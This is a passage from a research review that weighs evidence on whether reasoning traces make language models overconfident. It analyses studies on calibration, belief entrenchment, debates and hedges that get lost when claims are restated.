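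These are relative positions, and a longer trace lowers them by itself. Suppose a low-effort trace has 1,000 tokens and a high-effort one has 8,000, in line with the eightfold growth on SimpleQA. The wrong answer then first appears at about

$$0.457 \times 1{,}000 = 457 \text{ tokens} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.172 \times 8{,}000 = 1{,}376 \text{ tokens}.$$

At high effort, the wrong answer appears after about three times as many tokens. It would appear earlier only if the traces had grown by a factor of less than 2.7. The calculation is rough because it multiplies averages and because the model gets different questions wrong at each effort level, but the percentages are not evidence that the model commits to an answer sooner.

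In the example, the amount of text after the wrong answer first appears grows from 543 tokens to 6,624, about twelve times as much. The study also found that the wrong answer recurs more often in longer traces, frequently with invented details around it. Repeating the answer doesn't always mean endorsing it, since some mentions of 2005 in the Mylopoulos trace express doubt about it.

### Why computation cannot supply a missing fact

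Zhao and colleagues add a theoretical argument, which concerns what they call arbitrary facts. The correct answer $A$ to such a question is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates, and knowing other facts doesn't help. A stranger's birthday is close to this. During training, the model $\hat{p}$ may or may not have picked up something about the fact. Afterwards it writes a transcript $T$, from which comes the final answer $\hat{R}$. Any connection between the answer and the truth has to run through the trained model:

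$$A \to \hat{p} \to T \to \hat{R}.$$

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that information about $A$ cannot increase along such a chain:

$$I(A;\hat{R}) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;\hat{p}).$$

Here $I(A;X)$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $A$, and everything is conditional on the question. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate:

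$$P(\hat{R} \ne A) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

With 1,000 candidate answers and a model that learned nothing about the fact, the inequality implies an error rate of at least 90%, however long the model reasons. This bound is loose, since blind guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The inequality counts "I don't know" as an error, so if the model answers 20% of such questions, it answers at least 10% of all the questions incorrectly. If reasoning leads it to answer 70%, that minimum rises to 60%.

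If the model has no information about the fact, its transcript has none either, so a rational reasoner would finish with the same one-in-a-thousand confidence in each candidate as it had at the start.

But the theorem doesn't predict a rise. It limits accuracy, and a model could reason for an hour and still decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues say they observed, rather than derived, that reasoning makes some models more willing to answer. The theorem also permits large gains in accuracy when a model has learned the relevant facts but still has to find or combine them. GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 14.6% with almost no reasoning to 64.9% at low effort.

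One experiment tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on questions that require hard-to-find documents. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%.

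### Judging how sure the experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in much finer steps. They took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors mark findings with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, and asked the model to restore the marks after removing them. They scored the marks from 0 to 3 and compared averages. The model was 6% overconfident with no reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, in which cancer researchers had classified substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

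Accuracy lagged behind confidence. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to a peak of 45.0% at budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, then fell to 35.7% at 768. It returned to 41.7% only at 24,576 tokens. On the cancer data, reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, with no initial rise.

These results measure how the model judges other people's confidence, not how confident it is itself. A model could restore every mark as "high" with very little confidence in its choices and still count as overconfident under this method. In the cancer data, erring upwards means rating a substance as more dangerous than the experts do, which could be caution. The study does suggest that a few hundred tokens of reasoning lead the model to treat statements as better established than they are. That would be consistent with reasoning that mostly produces support for whatever is under discussion,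 though the study does not test the model's own hedged guesses.

When Lacombe and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements reached 88.3%. They conclude that the model had lacked evidence more than reasoning ability. But the comparison favors search, because the IPCC reports print each statement's confidence level beside it, and the model may simply have found the answers.

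### Answer probability in vision-language models

*The Cost of Reasoning* measures a model's confidence more directly, using the probability the model assigns to its answer. In the paper's opening example, the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning, though the correct answer is 2. With reasoning, the probability of "3" rises as the trace approaches that answer and ends higher than it is without reasoning.

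Answer probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers, but a rational reasoner's final answers can show that pattern too, so the calibration figures are stronger evidence. When four instruction-tuned models reasoned before answering questions from four datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their answer probabilities got worse in 13 of the 16 combinations. InternVL3-9B's ECE on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.6%. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but greater overconfidence is the natural explanation, since reasoning tended to raise answer probabilities and this model became no more accurate.

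To find out whether the model's own text was responsible, the researchers took finished traces from Qwen3-VL-8B, blanked out every mention of the eventual answer and measured the probability of that answer again. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The results are for 3,900 questions that combine a picture with general knowledge:

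| What the model had before it when giving the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with mentions of the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Trace with as many random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

In the three conditions with a trace, the answer stayed the same and only the text around it changed. Removing the model's earlier mentions of its answer restored nearly all the information that reasoning had destroyed. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, although random blanking also did a lot of damage on MathVista, probably because it broke up the calculations.

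Some of the paper's other findings seem to count against the view. Two other measures of confidence, the model's own report of whether its answer was correct and the agreement among ten sampled answers, showed no systematic inflation. The calibration of the agreement measure improved with reasoning in all 16 combinations. Longer traces also went with lower confidence, but this is weaker evidence. Models write more about hard questions, so a comparison across different questions shows little about how confidence changes as a single trace grows.

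However, neither of these measures depends on the text of the original trace. The self-report prompt contained the image, the question and the answer, but not the reasoning that led to the answer. Agreement compares ten separate traces, each starting afresh from the question. If each trace ended with high confidence in a different wrong answer, agreement would still be low. Both measures could therefore stay steady even if confidence builds up within a trace and does not last beyond it. Their steadiness also does not show how much of the inflation would reach a reader, who sees words and not token probabilities.

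### Which models and tasks showed entrenchment

The Martingale Score, which is positive when there is entrenchment, relies instead on how a judge model reads the text. He and colleagues computed it for six models on three tasks: forecasting events, assessing contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding from the reviews whether a conference should accept a paper. The scores below are per reasoning step, without a special system prompt. An asterisk marks a score that differs from zero at the 5% level. The last column gives scores for debates in which two copies of the model argued opposite sides of each forecasting question.

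| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper decisions | Forecasting by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067* | 0.073* | −0.044 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.050* | 0.068* | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | 0.116* | 0.103* | −0.093 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | 0.121* | 0.101* | −0.020 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.142* | 0.089* | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.104* | 0.082* | 0.010 |

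With two further system prompts included, 51 of the 54 scores for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. If the readings centre on 50% and every step has the average effect, a reading that starts at 60% rises after ten steps to about 64% on a forecast and 77% on a contested opinion.

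Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Their average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Telling them to hold on to their initial belief should have raised the score, but the average rose only to 0.082. All three negative scores came from this prompt on paper decisions, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. These negative scores may occur because the prompt produces initial beliefs so extreme that later readings have little room to move except back towards the middle. If so, the score would fail to detect the most stubborn reasoning.

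None of the scores in the debate column differs reliably from zero, but they are too imprecise to show that opposition cures entrenchment. One score of −0.093 is not significant at the 5% level, so its standard error must be nearly 0.05 or more. That is larger than the average effect of 0.037 that the researchers found without debate, so entrenchment of that size could easily go unnoticed. On paper decisions, debate scores were positive for every model and prompt, and 11 of the 18 were significant.

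He and colleagues also found that forecasts were worse in set-ups whose Martingale Scores were further from zero. They measured forecast quality with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A Martingale Score of about 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The link appeared across combinations of model, prompt and method, so it may partly reflect weaker models doing badly on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that they could not demonstrate the link for paper decisions. A judge whose own readings drift can produce a positive slope, so the Martingale Scores are better evidence that entrenchment is common than of its exact size.

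### Debates in which both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) uses a design that holds accuracy fixed. Ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds, with 60 debates in each condition. After each of its speeches, a model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Every debate has one winner, so the average debater wins half the time, whatever the debaters have read or written. The overconfidence gap is therefore the mean bet minus 50, which can be calculated without judging the debates.

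| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | +10.3 |
| Identical models | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | +11.1 |
| Identical models, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | +7.1 |
| Identical models, bets visible to both | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | +10.7 |

In debates between identical models, the gap grew from 14 points to 25 by the end. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides finished with a bet of at least 75.

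Each debater placed its opening bet after writing its own speech and before reading any of its opponent's. In later rounds it had seen all the earlier speeches and its own latest one, but not its opponent's latest, so by the closing bet it had seen three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. The rise in confidence might come from this order, since each bet directly followed a speech the model had written to make its own case. The order doesn't excuse the rise, because a rational debater would allow for the speech it had not yet read.

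When Prasad and Nguyen told the models their exact odds, the average opening bet was 50, but Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36 and Qwen-Max at 43, while others opened above 50. The standard deviation of the bets then fell from 13.6 to 9.0. Part of the average's rise to 57.1 may therefore come from bets that started too low moving up. The increase in the last round, from 55.8 to 57.1, was not statistically significant.

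The study is the best evidence here that a model's stated confidence can grow while its accuracy stays the same. Unlike the model that gave the footbridge answer, the debaters were told to argue one side, predicted whether they would win rather than whether a claim was true, and received new text from an opponent each round. The last difference makes the result more striking, because confidence rose even though half the new arguments were against them. But the instruction to win may have biased the debaters in a way that wouldn't affect a model answering an ordinary question.

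### The Hypothesis Lock-In model

Hiremath and Hiremath formalize this view in a three-stage model they call Hypothesis Lock-In. First, the language model draws a hypothesis $h_0$ from the answers that seem plausible given the question. It then writes a reasoning trace, choosing each token based on the question, $h_0$ and everything written so far. Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence based on the whole text.

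To get from there to overconfidence, the paper defines the consistency of a trace as the share of its tokens that support the hypothesis. If $S_t$ of the first $t$ tokens support it, the consistency at that point is

$$C_t = \frac{S_t}{t}.$$

The argument then needs these assumptions:

- The hypothesis never changes, so whether the answer is right depends only on the initial draw.
- The chance that the next token supports the hypothesis never falls as the trace grows.
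- Stated confidence never falls when consistency rises.

Accuracy is then stuck at the share of questions on which the initial hypothesis is right, while confidence climbs with consistency.

The second assumption is weaker than it looks. If each token has a 70% chance of supporting the hypothesis, the expected consistency is 70% whether the trace has ten tokens or ten thousand. Confidence grows in this model only if later tokens are more likely to support the hypothesis, and the paper gives no measurements to show that they are. Its appendix introduces the chance of support as a constant, then treats it as something that could rise. Measuring consistency by the number of supporting statements instead of their share would avoid this problem, but that would be a different model.

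The argument depends mostly on its first assumption, which rules out correction from the start. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models can change their minds partway through, and their own data suggest that Llama-3.1-8B benefited from more reasoning. They used prompts to set its four reasoning budgets, ranging from "answer directly" to an instruction to try several approaches and check the work.

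| Reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Implied mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, whereas lock-in would widen it while accuracy stayed level. The gap widened only between light and medium reasoning, by 8.7 points, of which falling accuracy accounts for 7.9 and rising confidence for 0.8. Mean confidence was already above 95% with no reasoning, so it had less than 5 points left to rise, and these answers do not show what happens to a guess that starts out hesitant.

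Light reasoning looks worst only in the last column, where all four ECE figures are too small to be possible given their gaps. Measured by the gap, light reasoning did almost as well as heavy reasoning.

The usable responses, 42% of the total, also leave out many of the most relevant answers, including refusals, hedged replies and replies that put confidence into words, such as "moderately confident", when the researchers wanted a number. Excluding these answers removes expressed doubt from the sample, and may remove more at one budget than at another. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that this could account for some of the overconfidence they found.

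They also cite the persistence of some wrong answers as a further sign of lock-in. Asked whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C, the model wrongly answered "yes" with full confidence both without reasoning and after light reasoning. But these were separate runs, and neither began with the other's answer in its text. A model that misunderstands the logic would make the same mistake in both runs without any lock-in.

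## The view that later confidence is often earned and drift has no fixed direction

On this view, a model that grows more confident as it writes has usually made progress on the question. It may open with "I'm not exactly sure", compare a few candidates and reject all but one. It then has better grounds for its answer than at the start, even though it has looked nothing up, because its first guess used only part of what it knew. Supporters also say that a model's own text can raise its confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model, the question and the results of the reasoning.

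### Calibration at successive points in a trace

The main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025). Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, with ordinary models built on the same four base models of about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. They prompted each model to work out an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

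The paper reports that the reasoning models did better on all three measures of confidence (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons, but its tables support only 32. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE (0.105) than its ordinary counterpart (0.094), which is a fourth exception that the paper doesn't count. The tables also give identical figures, to three decimal places, for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Without the duplicate, the reasoning models did better in 26 of 30 comparisons, still a clear result.

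Higher accuracy does not explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and its non-reasoning counterpart had similar accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%), but R1-Distill-Qwen had a much lower expected calibration error (0.042 against 0.129). On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its counterpart despite being less accurate (57.0% against 64.0%).

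To see when the improvement happened, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model give an answer and a confidence label at each. They did this on the two factual sets, where accuracy changes little. Calibration improved steadily along the reasoning models' traces in nearly every case. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning, so writing more text was not enough to improve calibration. The result fits the gradual rise in confidence that ConfLens found in honest traces, but it doesn't show which way confidence moved, because the paper reports errors at each cut, not average confidence.

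In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions on facts and mathematics to DeepSeek R1-32B, and controlled how long it reasoned by adding the word "Wait," whenever it would have stopped early. As reasoning increased from 100 to 500 tokens, accuracy rose from 41% to 63%, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

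That is the opposite of creep, though the model remained far too sure of itself. After reasoning, its mean confidence was about

$$0.63 \times 95\% + 0.37 \times 80\% \approx 89\%,$$

which exceeds its accuracy by 26 points. Before reasoning, its confidence in wrong answers was above 80%, so by the same calculation its mean confidence was at least 86% and the gap at least 45 points. Reasoning therefore cut the gap by 19 points or more, mainly by raising accuracy.

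The results on factual questions are harder to reconcile with the opposing view. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on these hardly moved, from 51% to 53%, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Reasoning can improve confidence in this way without correcting any answers. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. After reasoning, it is 90% confident in 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 30% confident in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Accuracy and mean confidence are both still 60%, but the model's confidence is now higher for the answers that are more likely to be right. The 30-point rise on half the questions is earned, because 90% of those answers are right.

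### Which parts of the reasoning help

Yoon and colleagues then took finished traces from R1-Distill-Qwen, removed one feature at a time, and had the model answer again from the edited versions. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. In one version, it deleted or rephrased expressions of confidence and doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it kept only the passages that directly supported the final answer, which removed the alternatives R1-Distill-Qwen had considered and its changes of direction.

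| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| No reflection on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of confidence or doubt | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

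Accuracy stayed within about a point across the four versions with reasoning, so the differences in ECE come from the model's stated confidence. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most. With only support for the answer left in the trace, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace. This agrees with the masking experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning*, where blanking out mentions of the answer undid most of the harm. In both experiments, text that favours the answer makes a model too sure, and the pruning experiment suggests that text about other possibilities lowers its confidence. But the pruned traces were also shorter, and Yoon and colleagues did not test equally short traces with the alternatives left in.

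In the third row, the model became overconfident once the expressions of doubt were gone, even though the argument in the trace was otherwise largely the same. On TriviaQA, it almost always chose the 95% or 65% level. A model's own hedges therefore seem to influence the confidence it reports later, and a trace that stops hedging partway through may raise the model's stated confidence as well as the reader's.

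Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this slower style of thinking. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished trace brought no reliable improvement. Podolak and Verma found gains with the same method, but they started from no reasoning, and most of their gain came within the first few hundred tokens. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

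One of Podolak and Verma's traces shows an earned rise in confidence. Asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, DeepSeek R1-32B writes that it is "not exactly sure". It mentions that the University of Cambridge has many museums, then becomes "pretty sure" because it has "seen pictures of it before". It rules out Oxford because the big museum there is the Ashmolean, and finishes with "definitely in Cambridge", which is correct. The wording changes in the same way as gpt-oss-20b's shift from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure", and the memory of pictures is invented, like gpt-oss-20b's half-remembered CV. But the comparison with Oxford was a proper check, because it used a true fact to distinguish the two candidates.

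A correct trace can still end with a hedge. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen correctly identifies the Order of the Elephant as Denmark's highest order but writes that it is "not 100% sure" in its last lines.

Podolak and Verma go further and argue that the model cannot usefully estimate its uncertainty until it has written out the alternatives. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini read the traces and estimate how likely each candidate was to be the final answer. At about 3,400 tokens, the spread of its estimates predicted errors about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.851 respectively. The trace evidently contains enough information to judge the answer, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek lacked that information before writing it. GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions without the traces. And *What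 Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that GPT-3.5's answer probabilities separated right from wrong multiple-choice answers with an AUROC of 0.751 before it had written any explanation. Reasoning may help a model state uncertainty that was already present in its output distribution.

### Beliefs that overreact to new data

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found that models let go of their first ideas when evidence arrives, which is evidence against the view that they are stubborn by nature. Five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched seven datasets for the best protein, catalyst or other recipe. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few candidates and received their measured results. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning trace from each round and estimated the probability the model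 assigned to each ingredient being in the best candidate. The researchers also inferred beliefs from what the models chose to test, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76. They left one dataset out of this analysis because its recipes were hard to break into separate beliefs.

The study computes a Martingale Score from these readings and corrects it for the judge's errors, which would otherwise make a rational reasoner appear to overreact. The correction uses readings of the same belief from three successive rounds, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$:

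$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_1,\, p_3 - p_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(p_1,\, p_2)}.$$

The judge's error in the first round cancels out of both covariances if it is unrelated to the judge's errors in the two later rounds. This assumption is reasonable here because the judge read each round separately, though a judge that always overrated the same ingredient would violate it. For a simulated rational reasoner with noisy readings, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002.

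The second test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a rational reasoner, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average. If a belief in two options goes from 50–50 to 90–10, the movement is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, and uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.18, a drop of 0.32. If the belief then returns to 50–50, total movement is 0.64 but uncertainty is back at 0.50. A reasoner who regularly swings back and forth like this is reacting too strongly to each piece of evidence.

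Both tests pointed to overreaction in every round, including when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels or disguised the problem as a choice among cars, animals and trees. The first results moved beliefs roughly three times as far as later ones.

This rules out entrenchment from one round to the next in these tasks. The result is compatible with that of He and colleagues, who found entrenchment in reasoning where no data arrived between steps, and the biochemistry study presents the two findings as complementary. A model can still be overconfident without being entrenched. If it jumps from 30% to 90% on a single noisy measurement, for example, it may well be too sure. The models also depended heavily on the candidates listed in the prompt. Their proposals stayed close to that list, even though 92% of the traces mentioned exploring. When the researchers removed the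 list and left the agent only a statistical tool, it made bolder choices.

### Repeating an answer and elaborating on it

The opposing view depends on a model's own output raising its confidence without new data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, isolated one form of this by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The model wrote one letter per line, with all its earlier answers in context, and the researchers read the exact probability of every option before each new answer.

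As Llama-3.1-8B reread its own answers to questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the prompt already contained a few answers that the model had given independently, and after the researchers fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

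Stable beliefs were not necessarily more accurate. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 78.0% when the model answered once to 50.0% when it answered repeatedly without the independent answers in the prompt. Adding five of them to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78.0%. The prompt's sample output, a column of letters, may have contributed to the drop, although Kim and colleagues argue that the models copied only its layout.

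A stable average also does not rule out lock-in. If a model repeats its first choice forever with complete certainty, each option's average over many runs stays the same, as it did for the hypothetical model that picked its answer at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of coherence does not guarantee calibration. A model that outputs only letters also has no chance to invent supporting details, as the model did in the Mylopoulos trace.

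*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) studies outputs closer to ordinary prose. Three models answered a question and then responded to four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", with the whole conversation in context. Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise over the five turns. The table shows the change in stated confidence from the first turn to the last, in percentage points.

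| Model | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Only Claude's overall fall was statistically significant (p = 0.029). Taken at face value, the results show that elaborating on an answer can lower confidence as well as raise it. But each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, five of each kind, and Claude's fall comes almost entirely from the five open-ended ones. On factual questions, the models' confidence began at 98–100%, so it had little or no room to rise. The study therefore provides little evidence about answers that begin with a hedge.

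It is also unclear how Harshavardhan measured the change. According to the paper, the confidence figures come from the follow-up "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?" This follow-up appeared once per question, at a random position, so it cannot by itself measure confidence at both the first turn and the fifth. It also doesn't call for a number, and its wording encourages the model to express doubt.

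The calibration results are weaker still. Harshavardhan reports that Gemini's ECE stayed flat at about 0.333 during the conversation but dropped from 0.327 to 0.005 when the model answered the same question repeatedly in fresh contexts. He concludes that conversation suppresses a natural improvement. But fresh contexts cannot influence one another, so a model cannot improve from one to the next. The ECE also varied during the conversation, with values of 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333.

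The scoring probably accounts for these jumps. Five of the 15 questions were open-ended, with no single right answer, and the paper describes Claude's accuracy scores on them as near zero. A model that is almost fully confident throughout, right on the other ten questions and marked wrong on these five has an ECE of about 5/15, or 0.333. An ECE of 0.005 would fit scoring that marked the same five right or left them out. The changes in confidence are weak evidence that drift has no fixed direction, and the changes in ECE can't be used to judge calibration.

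### Does an opening hedge cover the whole answer?

Even when the wording becomes firmer, a defender of the model can argue that the opening hedge still applies. People often say "I'm going from memory here" once and then speak plainly, and listeners don't take them to be growing more certain. On this reading, the whole footbridge answer is tentative. Its last sentence means that if the bridge dates from 1987, it predates the safety code, and repeating "may" in every clause would only make the answer tedious.

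The objection is a good one against any method that scores each sentence alone. But it is weaker than it seems, because later claims usually depend on more than the hedged one. If 1987 is 60% likely to be the right date, and the town's exemption from testing is 90% likely given that date, the chance that both hold is only 54%. Even a reader who stayed 60% confident throughout would be slightly too confident in the combined account, and each further inference would widen the gap.

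Readers notice hedges at the start of an answer, but whether they carry the doubt forward has to be tested. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested what happens when more text follows. In its second experiment, 179 participants judged how likely a model's answer was to be right. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. With GPT-3.5, for example, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the expression of confidence.

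Readers followed the opening phrase closely, trusting "not sure" less than "somewhat sure" and "somewhat sure" less than "sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. Since each question appeared equally often in every style, easier questions do not explain the difference.

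One of the long explanations, about two carts that collide and stick together, opens with the hedge "I am not completely sure that the answer is [A]" but ends by stating flatly that the carts "would indeed have the same velocity". Other explanations contain more hedges later in the text, so the experiment does not isolate hedges that appear only at the start. If anything, repeated hedges should have kept confidence down in the long versions.

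Newer work suggests that readers also treat hedges as local. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system over several turns. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the system was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct, unhedged turns hardly changed, from 79% to 74%. When the system placed its own hedges, it left some errors unhedged, and acceptance of those errors rose from 56% to 62%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with readers taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance. These hedges were on separate turns, and readers may treat sentences within one answer differently.

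General warnings seem to have little effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers attached to advice on health, finance and other subjects, and found that people still tended to rate the advice as credible. The position of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference. This result is evidence against relying on one opening sentence to qualify everything below it, although a publisher's disclaimer differs from a model's doubt about a particular date.

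Readers can find doubtful passages without being told where they are. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything uncertain in long model-written answers. They marked single words, whole sentences, longer passages and contradictions between sentences, and very specific details often made them suspicious. However, the task told them to look for problems, and someone who only wants an answer may read less carefully. The participants also found it hard to decide how much text a given doubt covered.

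So the objection holds for an attentive reader of the complete answer, but many other readers take later unhedged sentences as stronger claims, even if the opening hedge was meant to apply to them.

### Where the two views part

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. In mathematics, working through a problem can make a model's answer more likely to be right. Podolak and Verma's model went from 27% to 56% accuracy on mathematics questions with about 200 tokens of reasoning. On arbitrary facts, Zhao and colleagues' theorem limits accuracy however long the model writes. If accuracy cannot rise, an increase in average confidence is justified only if the model was underconfident at the start. Otherwise, reasoning can improve the model's confidence judgments only by raising confidence in some answers and lowering it in others.

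Both sides tested factual recall, so the type of question cannot fully explain the difference. How much the models knew may partly explain it. Yoon and colleagues' models answered about 70–80% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while GPT-5 scored only 41.4% on SimpleQA, even with some reasoning. The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted how often models answered instead of declining, whereas Yoon and colleagues had their models answer every question and rate their confidence.

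Considering alternatives can make later confidence deserved when the model has information that counts for one and against another. Without such information, a trace that lists alternatives may only look careful. Considering alternatives helped calibration in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, but gpt-oss-20b also considered several years for the Mylopoulos fellowship before it settled on a wrong one. It had no information to distinguish between the years, so it made up sources. DeepSeek R1-32B, by contrast, had information about which museum was in Oxford.

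## The view that hedges are lost when claims are restated

Firmer wording may be a side effect of repeating a claim, rather than a sign that the model has become surer, as both earlier views assume. "The bridge may have opened in 1987" consists of a claim and a qualifier. A restatement has to keep the claim, but it can leave out "may" and still look faithful. The model's estimate of the probability that the date is right could stay at 60% throughout.

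Small losses can add up because a claim restated without its hedge, such as "the bridge opened in 1987", doesn't show that it once included a "may". Suppose each restatement is based only on the previous one, drops the hedge 20% of the time and never restores it. After five restatements, the hedge survives in $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of cases. But if restatements also added a hedge to 20% of unhedged claims, a set of claims that started half hedged would stay half hedged. The view therefore needs evidence that restatements drop more hedges than they add.

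### Comparing two versions of a sentence

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, looked for that evidence in rewriting tasks. If $c(x)$ is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then a rewrite $x_M$ of an original $x_o$ changes it by

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ is not zero, and it divides into increases and decreases.

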